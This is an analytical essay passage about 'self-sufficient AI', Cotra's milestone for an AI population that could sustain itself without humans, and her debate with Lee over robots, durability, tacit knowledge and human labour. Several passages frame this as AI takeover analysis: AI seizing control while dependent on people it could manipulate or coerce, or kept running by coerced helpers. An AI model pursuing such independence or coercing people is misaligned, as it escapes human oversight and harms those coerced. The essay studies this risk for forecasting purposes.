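Made-up numbers show how this could mislead an observer. Suppose the first arm's parts are 0.1 mm out of place, each arm's errors are 1.5 times its parent's, and an arm stops working at 1 mm. The sixth arm's parts are about 0.76 mm out of place, so it still works, but the seventh's are about 1.14 mm out of place, so it fails. Someone who watched only the first five copies would have seen them all succeed. If every arm could remove half of the error while building the next, the errors would shrink by a quarter in each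 generation.

Production can therefore sustain itself without people only if it also handles its own repair and quality control. A lunar factory could make all its own tools, but if it relied on people to recalibrate them every few years, it would degrade without those people.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra has proposed a milestone that combines these requirements. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she describes a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She compares this to a definition of AGI that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the year before.

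At first, such a population could grow by running its software more efficiently on the chips it already had. Eventually it would need more chips. Its robots would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch circuits into them, build buildings and power stations, and repair everything that broke. Over longer periods, the population would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

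Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns against treating the time before the milestone as safe, since AI systems might take control while still depending on people, whom they could manipulate or coerce.

She also admits that there will probably be an ambiguous period, when robots are common and AI systems do most of the research but people still do odd jobs throughout the chain of production. Nobody will be sure how replaceable those people are.

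In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, she suggested weaker milestones. One is an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain if they wore cameras and earpieces so that the AI systems could tell them what to do. More generally, one could track how many people a given AI population still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions.

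### Two forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts for full self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He also thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that robots' hands are nearly as good as human ones, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold an object without crushing it. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because of their "brains". The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the argument that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar. Lee conceded that many cheap, reliable robots with bad hands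 could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's second objection is that robots break. A robot isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Cotra suggested extrapolating the trend once production was doubling every year and everyone agreed the robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but not that durability can be predicted the same way.

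The disagreement greatly affects estimates of how many robots will be working. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra mentions as a rough possibility, and double production every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years. If the robots last for decades, nearly all of them will still be working. If each lasts only a week, about 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year.

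A robot's durability also affects whether robots could sustain themselves. Suppose making one robot, including the mining and smelting, takes 2,000 hours of robot work. A robot that wears out after 1,000 hours could do only half the work of making its replacement, while one that lasts 20,000 hours could make ten. So even Cotra's extrapolation requires knowing how much of the work of making each new robot is still done by people, because the number of robots could rise while the factories making them still depend on people.

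Lee also expects the last human tasks to persist because it pays to keep them. A fixed, specialised machine may do 95–99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person carrying boxes to it and repairing it. He would therefore see a rapid increase in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra accepts that humanoids may be special, but she would also see progress if specialised machines took over more of the chain. The lunar factory gives Lee some support, since its designers had a similar reason to stop at 90–95%. But importing chips to the Moon was attractive because the Earth already made them cheaply. Human work might lose its cost advantage if general-purpose robots became cheap enough.

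### Knowledge that isn't written down

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working. AI systems might face the same problem if all the people died.

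Cotra replied that companies have a strong reason to train AI systems on such tasks before then, because chip production can't keep up with demand. Cotra also argued that sufficiently capable systems could relearn the work by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and improving by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automating the factories would pay so well, since he suspected that machines already do most of the routine work, but he agreed that people would be working on it.

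Cotra's second reply depends on the AI systems having enough time to experiment. If restarting chip production took them ten years and their existing chips lasted only five, they would fail, even though they would have succeeded with more time. Her first reply is safer in this respect, because the systems would already be doing the work when the people left. But it is less convincing for obscure suppliers. Collier pointed out that someone also has to mine the ores and organise transport, and that there may be less incentive to automate such work. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do this work too, much as today's language models learned many kinds of intellectual work at around the same time.

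Most of these tasks might also be avoidable. Cotra suggested that very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but he thinks a new technology of this kind might take decades. He compared the human body to a bird. Engineers have built aeroplanes, but they are nowhere near building something that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

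### How many people

The two also disagree about how far the number of people could fall. Cotra thinks that millions of robots and only thousands of people might be enough to sustain a sizeable AI population. Lee thinks that even if AI systems made all the decisions, they would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, to do what machines couldn't. He argues that these tasks would be too spread out for one group of people living in one place to do them all. If a mine in Chile needs someone for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine, and the same is true of every forest, telephone pole and crawl space.

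This number is hard to define. Cotra also asks how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, which is a different question from how many the systems need. Suppose a power station has 200 workers and needs any 50 of them. It would keep running if 150 people chosen in advance stayed at home. But if three-quarters of the workers died at random across a region with many such stations, some stations would probably lose more than 150 people and stop. The station could also do without any one of its workers, but concluding from this that people are no longer necessary would repeat the sorites argument.

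For Cotra's purposes, an approximate number may be enough. It would be hard to secretly secure the cooperation of a million people, but if AI systems needed only a few hundred, coerced or willing helpers could keep them going. She doesn't claim that anything special happens at exactly 1,000, but zero is different because it is the end of the scale.

### Robots and factories without staff

Companies have long been announcing factories without people. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese government study from the mid-1970s that planned a factory where a crew of 10 would replace about 750 workers. They also report that the Japanese manufacturer FANUC was about to open the machinery industry's first "unmanned" factory, where robots would make other robots with a supervisory staff of 100. The company expected output to roughly quadruple in five years with a staff of 200, less than a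 tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory of the same size.

By the early 2000s, FANUC's robots were reportedly building other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time. This is an impressive result on a month-long removal test, but it isn't evidence of closure, because the factory still depended on suppliers of metal, electronics and power that employed human workers.

Robot production has grown since then. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. But these are mostly specialised machines, like those Lee expects to keep working alongside people. Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids are made each year and agrees that they aren't very useful yet. Neither figure shows how much human work robot factories still need.

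Cotra suggests that someone map the whole chain of AI production and record which tasks are done by people and which by robots, for example in power stations and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Repeating this every year would show whether the human share was shrinking. The results would be better evidence than the number of robots, but they would still be a list of tasks, with the weaknesses of such lists.

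### How definite the endpoint is

Saying that production needs "no human work" requires deciding what counts as human work, just as calling a theatre "empty" requires deciding whether the ushers count. One decision is where the chain of production begins. An AI population might build its robots from the scrap of abandoned cities, using metal that people had mined and smelted. If scrap counts as a natural resource, like ore, the population may be self-sustaining for a very long time. If it counts as a stockpile, the population still depends on past human work. The same question arises for dams and roads that last a century. A reasonable answer is to let the population use whatever it finds, but require that it be able to replace each thing before it runs out or wears out.

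Another decision is how long the system has to last. Suppose an AI population can make everything except chips, and 10% of its chips fail each year.

| Years without people | Chips still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

This population would not be self-sustaining however many spare chips it had, because it makes no new ones. It might still seem to manage fairly well on a five-year test, and with enough spares it could grow during those years. "Indefinitely" is a vague word, and Cotra allows for growth to end at hard physical limits, just as Fermi's pile would eventually have used up its uranium. That vagueness doesn't affect the difference between a system that replaces its losses and one that is running down its stocks.

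One also has to decide whether unused abilities count. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that could run power stations with robots but never have, because people still do that work. If the people died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots before the power failed. Their success could depend on a detail like whether they had fuel for a week or for two months. Cotra counts only systems that would survive, so deployment matters as well as ability. She expects deployment to follow ability within a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers will want to automate as fast as they can. Someone with Lee's view of the last 1% of a job would expect a much longer delay.

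Once we have made these decisions, the question has a fairly definite answer, but finding it may be very hard. Nobody is going to test it directly by removing all people from the economy. A company could send one factory's staff home for a month, but the rest of the economy would still be supplying that factory. Even if every factory passed such a test, the whole economy might fail without people, for the reason the second economy illustrates.

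The period that Cotra expects is therefore ambiguous mostly because people lack information. The uncertainty is more like not knowing whether 93% immunity is enough to stop measles in a country than not knowing whether 30,000 people make a city. Better measurements could shorten the period, but it would still have no precise first day.

### If the supply ships stop

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has proposed a similar test for a city on Mars. He would consider the city self-sustaining once it could survive if supply ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. He has estimated that this would take about a million people.

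Musk's test removes imports but leaves the people in place, whereas Cotra's removes the people. A Mars city that depends on its residents' work could pass Musk's test but would fail Cotra's. A system can fail either test because it lacks one small item. A city that makes its own food, air and steel but imports a few kilograms of a catalyst for its air supply will not survive after the catalyst runs out.

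Stockpiles complicate the Mars test as well. Favourable launch dates come only about every 26 months, so any Mars city would regularly have to survive for two years without a delivery. Surviving that long would show only that it had stored enough supplies. A better sign of self-sufficiency would be that its stocks of every essential item stayed level or rose when no ships came.

The managers of a Mars city would know what it still needed from Earth, because every import would be on a ship's cargo list. They could watch the list get shorter and see which items were hardest to remove. There is no such list of the work people do for AI systems on Earth, and some of that work may be easy to overlook, such as a mechanic in Chile coming out twice a year to free a jammed conveyor.
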